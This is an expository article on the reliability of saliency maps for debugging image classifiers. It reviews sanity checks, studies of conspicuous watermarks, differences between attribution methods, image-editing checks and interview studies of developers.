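Suppose a developer opens a photograph of a Gila woodpecker and finds the saliency map brightest on the cactus. The natural conclusion is that the model recognises the bird by the cactus. But the same map could have come about in other ways:

- The model responds to something that the cactus happens to have, such as its green colour or ridged texture, and would respond in the same way to a green fence.
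- The cactus is the most conspicuous thing in the photograph, and the attribution method highlights conspicuous things whether or not the model depends on them.
- The method has put the bright patch in the wrong place. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, for example, so brightness that belongs to the bird's feet can spill onto the cactus under them.

As with the foxes in Colin's experiment, the map shows which part of the image the model relies on, but not which feature of that part. If the model relies on the color green, a developer who blames the cacti might try to fix the fault by collecting photographs of woodpeckers on leafy branches. Because the leaves are also green, the retrained model may have the same fault.

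The other two possibilities are failures of faithfulness, and researchers have argued since 2018 about how to test for it.

### Randomising the model

An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the bird and the cactus without any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like an edge detector's output, and they devised two checks. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map looks the same, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those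 of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed a lot when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, were scrambled almost at once.

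Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, an earlier version of this work, defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to develop. That version was *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. It measured similarity by ranking the pixels of each map by importance, after dropping the signs, and correlating the two rankings. The test images were handwritten digits on black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero, whatever the network. Those pixels tie in both maps. If a share $f$ of the pixels are zero in both and the other values are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image works out at

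$$\rho=\frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}$$

Two unrelated maps would have a correlation of 0.86 if half the pixels were black, and 0.98 if 80 per cent were black, which is about the share in a typical digit image. They would therefore look almost identical by this measure. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and when they kept all the pixels and the signs, it fell to zero. They claimed only that this experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

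The later paper reports results with and without signs, and the two sides largely agree on the numbers. The remaining practical problem is that developers look at pictures, and many pictures of Integrated Gradients maps leave out the signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network's map may be right to highlight the digit even if a random network's map does too. They built tasks where the correct map was known and differed from the obvious one. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one from a certain group of classes. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation passed the check it had previously failed, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network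 and both photographs for an untrained one.

They accept that a map used for debugging has to depend on the model, but they argue that the check, when done carefully, is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from mediocre ones. This is fairly reassuring for the woodpecker example, because the photograph contains both a bird and a cactus, and there is no reason to expect a randomised network's map to favour the cactus unless the cactus stands out.

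Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and argued that the check should not be used to rank methods at all. (The group includes Lapuschkin, who had found the photographer's tag with LRP, one of the methods that scored poorly.) One of their arguments concerns noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

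$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor almost vanishes and the "method" gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either. In a ResNet-34, where some connections skip over layers, the class scores still correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised one layer, so the model had changed less than the check assumes.

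They also tested faithfulness in a different way, by replacing regions of the image with a blurred copy and measuring how well the map predicted the change in the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the random-weights test.

This test also has weaknesses. The altered images are unlike anything in the training data, and a good average score is little evidence that a particular map is faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* points out that the usual scores measure how faithful a method is overall, while people making decisions, such as a developer looking at one bright cactus, often need to know whether an individual explanation is faithful.

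Despite both objections, the check has a modest use. If the map is just as bright on the cactus after every layer has lost its learned weights, the developer can't use it as evidence about this model. If the map changes, the method has passed only a minimal test, and the bright patch may still be wrong. Researchers still use the check in roughly this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the tests of fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic while acknowledging criticisms by Binder and colleagues.

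### Conspicuous marks

A saliency method can depend on the model and still give too much weight to whatever stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set and tested every network on all three kinds of image. The scores below are the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

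| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row relied on the watermark. Those in the middle row did equally well whether or not the watermark was informative. A useful attribution method should therefore make the watermark much brighter for the top row than for the middle one. To measure this, the researchers divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

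The ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. Across the networks in the top two rows, whether the test image had the watermark explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method. Whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark explained 2 or 3 per cent. An edge detector, which does not use a network, also gave the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was there.

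In another experiment, the researchers reversed the brightness values used to store the images, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The images looked the same to a person, and new networks trained on them did about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP (LRP-ε), adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The way these methods calculate importance may explain this. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the pixel value and the baseline, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that LRP-ε amounts to the gradient times the pixel value in certain simple networks. A pale watermark has large pixel values under the usual encoding and small ones under the reversed encoding, so its calculated importance would rise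 and fall with those values.

A second study altered the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In one training set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on this set scored 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when lightness no longer helped to tell animals from vehicles. Again, the share of importance that most methods assigned to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, and much less on whether the network had learned to use lightness. The exception was Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation.

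Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features drive the maps largely independently of the model, which slightly overstates their results. Maps for networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark clearly more importance than maps for the other networks did, and training accounted for up to a third of the variation in those comparisons. The networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on watermarked images (0.87 or 0.85, against 0.90), so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output, and a map that highlighted it was not simply wrong.

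The networks that had seen the watermark equally often on cats and dogs may also have used it, but harmlessly. If a watermark covers part of a dog, a good model can use the visible parts of the mark to estimate what the dog looks like underneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. The map would then correctly show that the pixels matter, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the model was using the watermark as a shortcut. Training the model to ignore the watermark might lower its accuracy.

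The study has other limits. The researchers dropped the signs from all the maps, a step Sundararajan and Taly had objected to. They tested five methods (Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP) on one type of convolutional network, but did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad probably shares the weakness to some extent, because its maps of X-rays responded to hospital tags that the sound models ignored.

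Clark and colleagues used LRP with the settings that had exposed the photographer's tag on the horse photographs, so their study raises the question of whether the map would have stayed dark over the tag if the classifier had ignored it. The classifier did rely on the tag, since removing it changed the classifier's answers. There is some evidence that the map would otherwise have stayed dark there, because the convolutional network's maps for the same collection were bright on horses and riders. But the two classifiers had very different designs, which could also explain the difference between their maps.

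### Two methods, one photograph

Developers who try a second attribution method often get a different map. In the experiment with reversed brightness, LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, while LRP-αβ, a variant of the same method, gave it more. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) also notes that recent studies have found inconsistencies in how useful the maps are as explanations.

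It's tempting to assume that one of the two maps must be wrong, but they may be measuring different things. Take an invented model that recognises the Gila woodpecker if it detects either the cactus or the beak:

$$F=\min(1,\;c+b)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the cactus is visible, $b$ is 1 if the beak is visible, and the photograph shows both. The methods divide the credit as follows.

| Method | Cactus | Beak |
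|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one object at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with equal weight on all four combinations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is zero because the image contains more than enough evidence, so changing it slightly doesn't affect the score. Occlusion gives zero because when one object is covered, the other is enough on its own. Integrated Gradients follows the score as both objects fade in together and splits the rise equally between them. LIME compares the average score with the cactus (1) to the average without it (0.5). Every number in the table is correct, but a developer who saw only the occlusion map would think the cactus was irrelevant, even though the model would still label any bird on a cactus a Gila woodpecker.

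Agreement between saliency methods is easier to overrate than disagreement. All five methods in the watermark study highlighted a mark that, for some of the networks, carried no information about the animal, so five matching maps would have given a developer false confidence. A second method is more informative if it works on a different principle from the first, as occlusion does from Grad-CAM.

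### How the display changes what people see

An attribution method returns numbers, and somebody has to choose how to display them as a picture. Most software stretches each map so that its smallest value gets the darkest colour and its largest the brightest. A map with almost no signal then looks as vivid as one with a lot. Sundararajan and Taly showed this with images of digits. As they randomised the network, the total of the values in each Integrated Gradients map shrank, as it should when the score falls, but the change wasn't visible in the stretched pictures. Using one colour scale for all the maps of a class would avoid the problem, as would printing the total next to each map.

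Taking absolute values also hides whether a region counts for or against a class. If the cactus counts against "Gila woodpecker", the map is just as bright there as if it counted in favour.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how the way a saliency map is drawn affects people's judgement of it. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50, and each person saw them either as heatmaps, as contour lines or as masks that reveal only the pixels above a threshold. For each of 60 photographs, participants looked at nine versions of the same map with different settings and picked all those that matched the object. The researchers deliberately chose maps that matched the object imperfectly.

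Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered the object and spilled beyond it, but only 2.4 when it covered just part of the object. This preference was strongest with heatmaps and contours, for which participants accepted 3.9 and 4.2 versions, compared with 2.6 for masks. Participants judged whether the map fitted the object, not whether the model had a bias, so the result does not apply directly to finding bias. But it suggests that if a heatmap covers both the woodpecker and the cactus, a developer may accept it as a map of the bird without investigating further.

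### A cue that is missing from the photograph

A map cannot highlight a cue whose absence caused a mistake, just as maps of untagged X-rays could not highlight a hospital tag. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The model learned to associate the square with sheep, so it often labelled sheep as cows in the test images, which had no square.

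They then computed a Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes, and it was bright mainly on the sheep. A developer would probably conclude that the model had misclassified the sheep based on its appearance, and might look for more pictures of woolly sheep. The actual cause was the missing red square in the corner, but an empty corner would look the same in a map from a model trained without red squares.

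The watermark study supports this with many more images. The watermark was always in the same place, so for the networks that relied on it, its absence indicated "cat" as reliably as its presence indicated "dog". Yet in images without the watermark, the saliency maps assigned that area only about average importance.

Bacha and George's remedy is to map the training images instead. For a given test image, they look for training images that would push the model's weights in the same direction:

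$$S=\cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\;\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on an image, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which moving the weights $\theta$ changes that error fastest, and the cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same. A high score $S$ means that learning from the training image also helps with the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a saliency map of the parts responsible for the score. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps were bright on the square.

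In a test of such maps on a small network, all but the most influential tenth of a training image's pixels were replaced with the dataset's average, and the network was trained on the result for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when a random tenth was kept, so the maps evidently contain some real information. But the method needs the training data and a gradient for every training image. It also starts from the plain gradient, so it has the same noise and is open to the same other doubts as gradient maps.

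In the woodpecker example, the equivalent mistake is classifying a woodpecker on a fence post as another species. The saliency map for that image may well highlight the bird, which is another reason to examine maps of correct predictions as well as mistakes.

### Checking the cactus

When Grad-CAM highlights the cactus, the easiest check is to make a second map with a different kind of method, such as occlusion. If occlusion also highlights the cactus, then covering the cactus changes the model's output, so the highlight is not an artefact of Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

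Randomising the weights takes a few lines of code. The developer copies the model, replaces all the copy's weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same photograph and class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a method called SEAMS, reports an example of a good result. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps from the trained and randomised models had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions the two maps selected shared only about 4 per cent of their combined area.

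Randomising the whole model is safer than randomising a single layer. In a demonstration in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the correlation between the maps before and after randomising one layer ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, depending on the layer. LIME maps need extra care because LIME divides the photograph into patches before running the model. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME maps for two of the networks kept much the same outlines after randomisation (a correlation of about 0.86), although the ranking of the pixels changed a lot. If a LIME map shows a crisp cactus-shaped patch, the evidence about the model is therefore the patch's brightness, since its shape shows only that the cactus has a clear outline.

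Editing the image is the most direct way to check whether the model relies on a highlighted region. In a hypothetical example, the model gives "Gila woodpecker" a probability of 0.92. The developer paints over the cactus in the colour of the sand, and the probability falls to 0.31. Painting over an equal area of plain ground instead lowers it only to 0.88.

The cactus edit lowered the predicted probability by 0.61, and the control edit lowered it by 0.04. This is good evidence that something in that part of the photograph matters a great deal to this prediction, and that the drop isn't just a reaction to painting over any area of that size. How many times larger the cactus edit's effect is depends on the scale. The ratio is about fifteen in probability but about seven in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the drops are 3.24 and 0.45.

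The edit does not show that the model has a concept of a cactus, because the paint removed the green, the ridges and the upright shape at once. The model's answer may not have changed either, since 0.31 could still be the highest probability among ten species. The developer tested only one photograph, and should repeat the edit on others before blaming the training data.

Further edits can separate the possibilities. If the developer turns the cactus brown and leaves its shape alone, the results should look roughly like this:

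| What the bright cactus means | Painting over it | Turning it brown | Map from the randomised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses its shape | large drop | small drop | cactus usually darker |
| The model uses its green colour | large drop | large drop | cactus usually darker |
| It is conspicuous but hardly matters | small drop | small drop | cactus may stay bright |
| The method misplaced the bright patch | small drop | small drop | depends on the method |

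The last two rows are hard to tell apart, but a developer rarely needs to, because in neither case is the cactus worth fixing.

Edits can mislead in both directions because, as with the grey box in occlusion, the model may react to the sand-coloured silhouette as well as to the missing cactus. In the watermark study, an unfamiliar mark was enough to make networks worse at telling cats from dogs. Binder and colleagues describe occluded images as "outlier-like" and used a blurred copy to keep their own edits closer to real photographs. The control in the example doesn't fully solve the problem, because sand-coloured paint is almost invisible on sand but may leave an obvious hole over a cactus. A fairer control would cover another object, such as a rock of the same size, and the developer could repeat both edits with blur or with texture copied from nearby. If the drop is large with one filling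 and small with the others, the filling is probably the cause.

A small drop can mislead too. The invented model that accepts either a cactus or a beak would show no drop when the developer paints over the cactus. Adding the cue to a photograph of something else avoids this problem, because that photograph lacks the right features for the class. Bacha and George compared the two approaches in a second experiment, with dogs, ships and cars. They put a coloured square on a growing share of the training images of dogs, from none to all. As the share rose, networks soon began to label ships with the square as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the square until almost every dog in training had one. Pasting the square onto a ship would therefore have exposed the fault at a much lower share than removing it from a dog. For the woodpecker, the equivalent test is to paste a cactus beside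 a hairy woodpecker and see whether the model labels it a Gila.

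## The effort and doubt that developers report

A developer who already suspects the cactus can check it with a second map and a few edits, but a developer at work may have thousands of classes and not yet suspect any particular problem. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five industry developers who used saliency maps in their jobs. They valued the maps, but said that searching for problems was exhausting, that they were unsure whether an odd map meant anything, and that they had trouble using what they found to improve the model.

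### Five developers who used saliency maps

The researchers advertised on a company bulletin and approached acquaintances in industry who used local explanations. All five people they recruited built convolutional networks. One was developing a fake-receipt detector, one worked on detecting and aligning faces, and one had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes. Another worked on classification and on locating things in images pixel by pixel, and the last worked on finding objects in images and video. They had three to eight years of experience in machine learning, with an average of 5.2. According to the paper's introduction, all five had more than five years of experience, but according to its table only one did. Three used saliency maps occasionally, one frequently and one always.

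The interviews lasted 54 minutes on average, and the shortest took 37. In each one, one researcher asked the planned questions and another followed up. Two researchers then labelled the records separately and discussed disagreements until they had a common set of themes, which makes the themes less likely to reflect one person's reading. But the team was also gathering ideas for DeepFuse, their own tool for correcting a model through its saliency maps, so they had a reason to notice problems that a tool could solve.

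All five developers gave strong reasons for using the maps, mainly that they wanted to know whether a model would generalise, meaning work on images unlike the ones it was trained on. The developer who worked on pixel-level localisation thought it more important for a model to rely on the right part of the image than to score well on test images, because no dataset represents every case equally. The object-detection developer treated an unreasonable map as a reason to go through his data. The developer with over 4,000 classes used maps to compare models. ResNets did well on one of his tasks and VGGs on another, and he said he could see why from the maps. But a saliency map can only show that two networks rely on different regions, not why one design suits a task better.

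### The labour of looking

Developers usually went through several rounds of picking images, computing maps, forming a guess, and picking more images to test it. The developer of the receipt detector wished he could check every map, but writing code to lay out many maps took effort and became impractical as the dataset grew. He normally settled for the images in one category that the model got wrong, or even fewer. This misses every implicit failure. Many of the five also did this work in groups, which took up colleagues' time. The face developer's team had built a web page where people could upload images and discuss the maps.

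The developer with the largest classifier had 4,000 to 5,000 classes and could consider only a few major ones. Sun and colleagues report him as saying that the mental effort grows exponentially with the number of classes. For looking at maps, this can't be literally true. Suppose a developer looks at ten maps per class for five seconds each:

$$4{,}000\times 10\times 5\text{ s}=200{,}000\text{ s}\approx 56\text{ hours}$$

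That is seven full eight-hour days. Increasing the number of classes by 25 per cent, to 5,000, would also increase the time by 25 per cent, to 69 hours, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of classes. If the effort instead grew exponentially, by just 1 per cent for each additional class, going from 4,000 to 5,000 classes would multiply it by about 21,000.

Effort grows faster when the developer compares classes with each other, as people did with the grosbeaks and goldfinches. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ classes, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of $n$. The last column of the table is based on five seconds per pair.

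| Classes | Ten maps per class | Pairs of classes | One look at every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 minutes | 45 | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | 499,500 | 694 hours |
| 4,000 | 56 hours | 7,998,000 | 11,108 hours |
| 5,000 | 69 hours | 12,497,500 | 17,358 hours |

A confusion matrix shows which classes the model mixes up, so nobody would look at all eight million pairs. The developer probably meant only that the effort rises steeply, and may have been thinking of comparisons like these.

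Five seconds per map is a reasonable guess. In the later test of DeepFuse, participants spent about 25 minutes on 500 images, or about three seconds each, but the tool had already sorted the maps.

But ten maps per class is too few to reliably find many faults. If the maps highlight the wrong thing in 5 per cent of a class's images, ten random maps have only a 40 per cent chance of including one of them. A 95 per cent chance requires 59 maps per class, which would take 328 hours to check across 4,000 classes at five seconds per map. Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool should take no more than an hour of a person's time. That is enough for 720 maps, or ten from each of 72 classes.

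Computing 40,000 maps takes only minutes with Grad-CAM, but with LIME it would take about twice as long as the 56 hours a person would need to look at them. The receipt developer also complained that creating maps took too long. If he used a fast method, most of that time must have gone into selecting images and writing code to display the maps. Better software could reduce that work, but software that only displays maps would not reduce the time spent looking at them.

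### A pattern or a fluke

The developers chose images largely by intuition, so they couldn't be sure they had found every important fault. When they found a map that highlighted something odd, they often couldn't tell whether it was noise or part of a pattern, and went by gut feeling. The face developer said that presenting good and bad maps often felt like cherry-picking, because a few examples weren't enough to tell whether a problem would recur.

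His doubt is justified, especially when a model has many classes. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 100 maps from a sound model looks odd by chance. A developer who looks at ten maps for each of ten classes would expect to see one odd map. With 4,000 classes, the developer would expect to see about 400, and about 17 classes would have two or more odd maps among their ten, which could be mistaken for a pattern even though they arose by chance.

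Developers can avoid cherry-picking by counting the odd maps in a random sample. Looking at 200 maps per class takes about 17 minutes for one class, but would take about 1,100 hours for all 4,000. Much of the developers' doubt therefore comes from looking at fewer maps to save effort. They could reduce it by looking at more, but only for the few classes they suspect most.

The developer who worked on pixel-level localisation made a related complaint that he had no measure of how much a fault mattered across the whole dataset. Counting odd maps measures this only partly, because the count doesn't show how many predictions depend on the odd feature.

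Sun and colleagues report that developers were unsure which images to check and how common a fault was. In the reported remarks, no developer questions whether the attribution method had marked the right pixels. Similarly, few participants in the bird-classifier sessions asked how the tool computed its maps. Saliency maps often highlight conspicuous marks whether or not the model relies on them, so these developers probably doubted the maps too little.

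### Did every participant find models hard to change?

Developers still have to fix the faults they find. The object-detection developer had seen completely unreasonable maps and learned little from them. He thought the model was missing something, perhaps in its architecture, and his team never solved many of the failures. The receipt developer tried adding data to counterbalance the class that failed, but the results were not promising. He also doubted that he could ever remove a bias completely with any tool.

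According to the paper's text, every participant agreed that changing a model based on such findings was difficult or often not feasible. This doesn't match the paper's table of which participants supported each theme.

| Participant's work | Effort of searching | Uncertainty | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake receipts | yes | yes | yes |
| Faces | yes | yes | |
| Over 4,000 classes | yes | yes | |
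| Classification and pixel-level localisation | | yes | |
| Objects in images and video | | | yes |

In the table, two of the five interviewees mention the difficulty of changing a model, three mention effort and four mention uncertainty. Another passage describes the difficulty of changing models as one of the most evident points of consensus, but credits the design idea based on it to the same two people. Perhaps all five agreed when the interviewers raised the subject, and the table lists only those who described a case of their own. But all the examples in the text come from those two, so two is the safer number.

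The table may also undercount complaints about effort. The developer who worked on pixel-level localisation searched for failures by hand and struggled when there were too many. The researchers classed this under his wish for a better interface, but it is also a complaint about effort. Counting it would bring the total to four out of five developers.

Whether two or all five developers reported the difficulty matters even in such a small study. If the five were a random sample of developers, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would be 12 to 77 per cent for a difficulty that two of them reported, and 57 to 100 per cent for one that all five reported. A reader relying on the text would therefore conclude that most developers have trouble changing their models, while one relying on the table could not tell whether the difficulty is rare or common.

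The five were not a random sample, however, because the researchers looked for people who already used saliency maps. This suited a study of how people use the maps, but it excluded developers who had tried them and given up, or had never seen a reason to try. The interviews therefore can't show how many developers find the maps worth the trouble. The selection's effect on the reported effort and doubt is harder to predict. People who found the search unbearable may have stopped using maps before the study, but regular users also know the difficulties best.

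The absence of a complaint from the interviews is also weak evidence that it is rare. Even with random selection, five interviews have a 95 per cent chance of including a given complaint only if at least 45 per cent of developers share it. The interviews are good evidence that these costs exist and of how they arise in practice, but not of how common they are.

Similar reports predate this study. Sun and colleagues write that even experienced engineers find it hard to spot and correct a model's weaknesses, citing *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), by Hong, Hullman and Bertini. Sungsoo Ray Hong worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

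### Helpful, but hard to check

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. Twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, the family of methods that produces saliency maps when the input is an image. Debugging was a goal for 53 per cent, and slightly more wanted to understand patterns in their data or to increase trust.

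When asked about difficulties, 44.1 per cent said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting the method into their existing workflow. The paper once says the latter group "could not" integrate explanations, but the answer they chose mentions only challenges. Even so, 76.5 per cent found the method at least moderately helpful, including 44.1 per cent who said it had helped significantly. Only one person said it had not helped at all.

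These answers are compatible, because a person can find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is correct. Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight expected them to be correct because the explanations matched what they already believed. This is risky when looking for bias, because a developer who expects the model to rely on the woodpecker will accept an inaccurate map that highlights the bird and miss the model's reliance on the cactus. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, as evidence that people sometimes praise explanation tools while misunderstanding and misusing them.

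In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people, 14 of them computer science students, to examine a model of Californian house prices using LIME and SHAP. (SHAP divides a prediction among the input features.) He had planted faults in one version of the data. For example, he replaced the median income in a quarter of the records that had high house values, and swapped the labels of the longitude and the number of households. Participants were generally positive about both methods, and felt that they understood the model and could be confident in it. But only two found a planted fault with SHAP, and one with LIME.

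This result is discouraging, although the participants were mostly students and neither method is a dedicated debugging tool. The study also used rows of numbers, so it provides no direct evidence about saliency maps on photographs. In another of Weber's surveys, with 17 people, half of the more experienced participants saw at least some benefit in LIME and SHAP for finding faults, and the other half were neutral. The less experienced participants were all uncertain or sceptical. Weber suggests that experienced users may mainly use such tools to confirm what they already suspect.

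People who work on language models sound less satisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees mostly used SHAP, LIME and gradient methods, which score words much as a saliency map scores pixels. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

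That finding is compatible with the 76.5 per cent in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues because the questions set different standards. A method can help moderately and still fall short of what its user needs. The interviewees' most common reason for wanting explanations was to justify a model's output and win users' trust, which may require more from an explanation than debugging does. A developer looking for a bug only needs a lead to follow up, but a doctor who has to act on the output needs to know that the explanation is right.

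### Developers who were not chosen for using maps

The 18 developers Balayn and colleagues interviewed for *Faulty or Ready?* are a useful contrast to the five in Sun's study. They worked at 17 organisations and were required to have experience with classification models but not with saliency maps. Most did not know the research on debugging models, and they generally did not use the tools that came from it.

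Some of the developers interviewed did not know, or did not remember, that a model can reach a correct answer through questionable features. Of the 14 with moderate or extensive experience in computer vision, about three-quarters discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewers prompted them. The interviewers had described a model trained on professional photographs of rooms from the web and meant for everyday pictures taken by blind users, which gave the developers good reason to expect hidden faults. For many developers, the main obstacle may therefore be that they don't start looking for faults, rather than the labour and doubt that Sun's participants described.

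None of the 18 interviewees could say precisely how to judge how severe a failure is, or when to accept one kind of failure to avoid another. One of Sun's participants wanted a measure of a fault's impact on the whole dataset. The 18 interviews suggest that developers lack such a measure for failures in general, including those they find without a saliency map.

### Which costs come from the maps?

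Developers also have to do a lot of manual work without saliency maps. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports preliminary interviews with four academic researchers with practical experience of maintaining neural networks. The findings do not mention saliency maps. The four used tracking software to follow a model's behaviour, but still relied on printed values, small tests and their own scripts to work out what had gone wrong. They also said that tutorials teach people to build models on tidy datasets but not to debug them.

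One of the four interviewees had found that a model was especially bad at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so they looked for datasets with many such names and retrained it. Poor accuracy on those names was enough to reveal the bias. Some developers search by hand and make repairs they are unsure of even when they don't use saliency maps, though four interviews are too few to show how common this is.

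Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine people who had used only interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation method. The researchers left these nine out of their main results but published their answers, which allows another comparison.

| Difficulty | 34 users of explanation methods | 9 users of interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
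| Checking the quality of an explanation | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Understanding results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the method into a workflow | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Computing resources or data | 29.4% | 0% |
| Choosing the method's settings | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a method | 23.5% | 11.1% |

In a group of nine, 33.3 per cent is three people, so only large differences are meaningful, but trouble with workflows seems to be about as common without separate explanation methods as with them. The heavy need for computing and data is the problem most likely to come from the methods themselves. Dhaini's interviewees also reported this problem, and said their usual methods become infeasible on large language models. A developer who uses Grad-CAM on an image classifier largely avoids it.

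The labour of summarising does seem particular to images. In Weber's housing data, every feature has a name, so a developer can average the importance of "median income" over thousands of records and get one number. Pixels have no such names, and the cactus is at the bottom right of one photograph and at the left of the next, so averaging the maps would blur it away. Someone has to look at each map and recognise the cactus, or the developer needs software or crowd workers to name the bright areas. Text is somewhere in between, because a word is spelled the same wherever it appears but its meaning can change with the sentence.

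Developers have reason to doubt whether an explanation is faithful with any attribution method and any type of data. It is harder to tell what a highlight means in an image than in a table, where a highlighted "median income" at least refers to a single column.

Choosing among methods is also a general problem. The 24 feature-attribution users in the survey named 16 different techniques. Across all explanation methods, 52.9 per cent of respondents chose theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent because it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research. An easy method saves effort at the start but may create more work later if its maps prove unreliable.

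### What developers ask for

Some of the improvements developers wanted were modest, and all of these would save time. The receipt developer wanted a graphical interface to sort and select maps by different criteria without writing code each time. The developer who worked on pixel-level localisation wanted software to summarise the failures or bring the interesting ones to the top, although software that picks out "interesting" maps can also hide the ones it ranks low. Dhaini and colleagues heard requests for faster methods, maintained libraries, and standard benchmarks for judging explanations.

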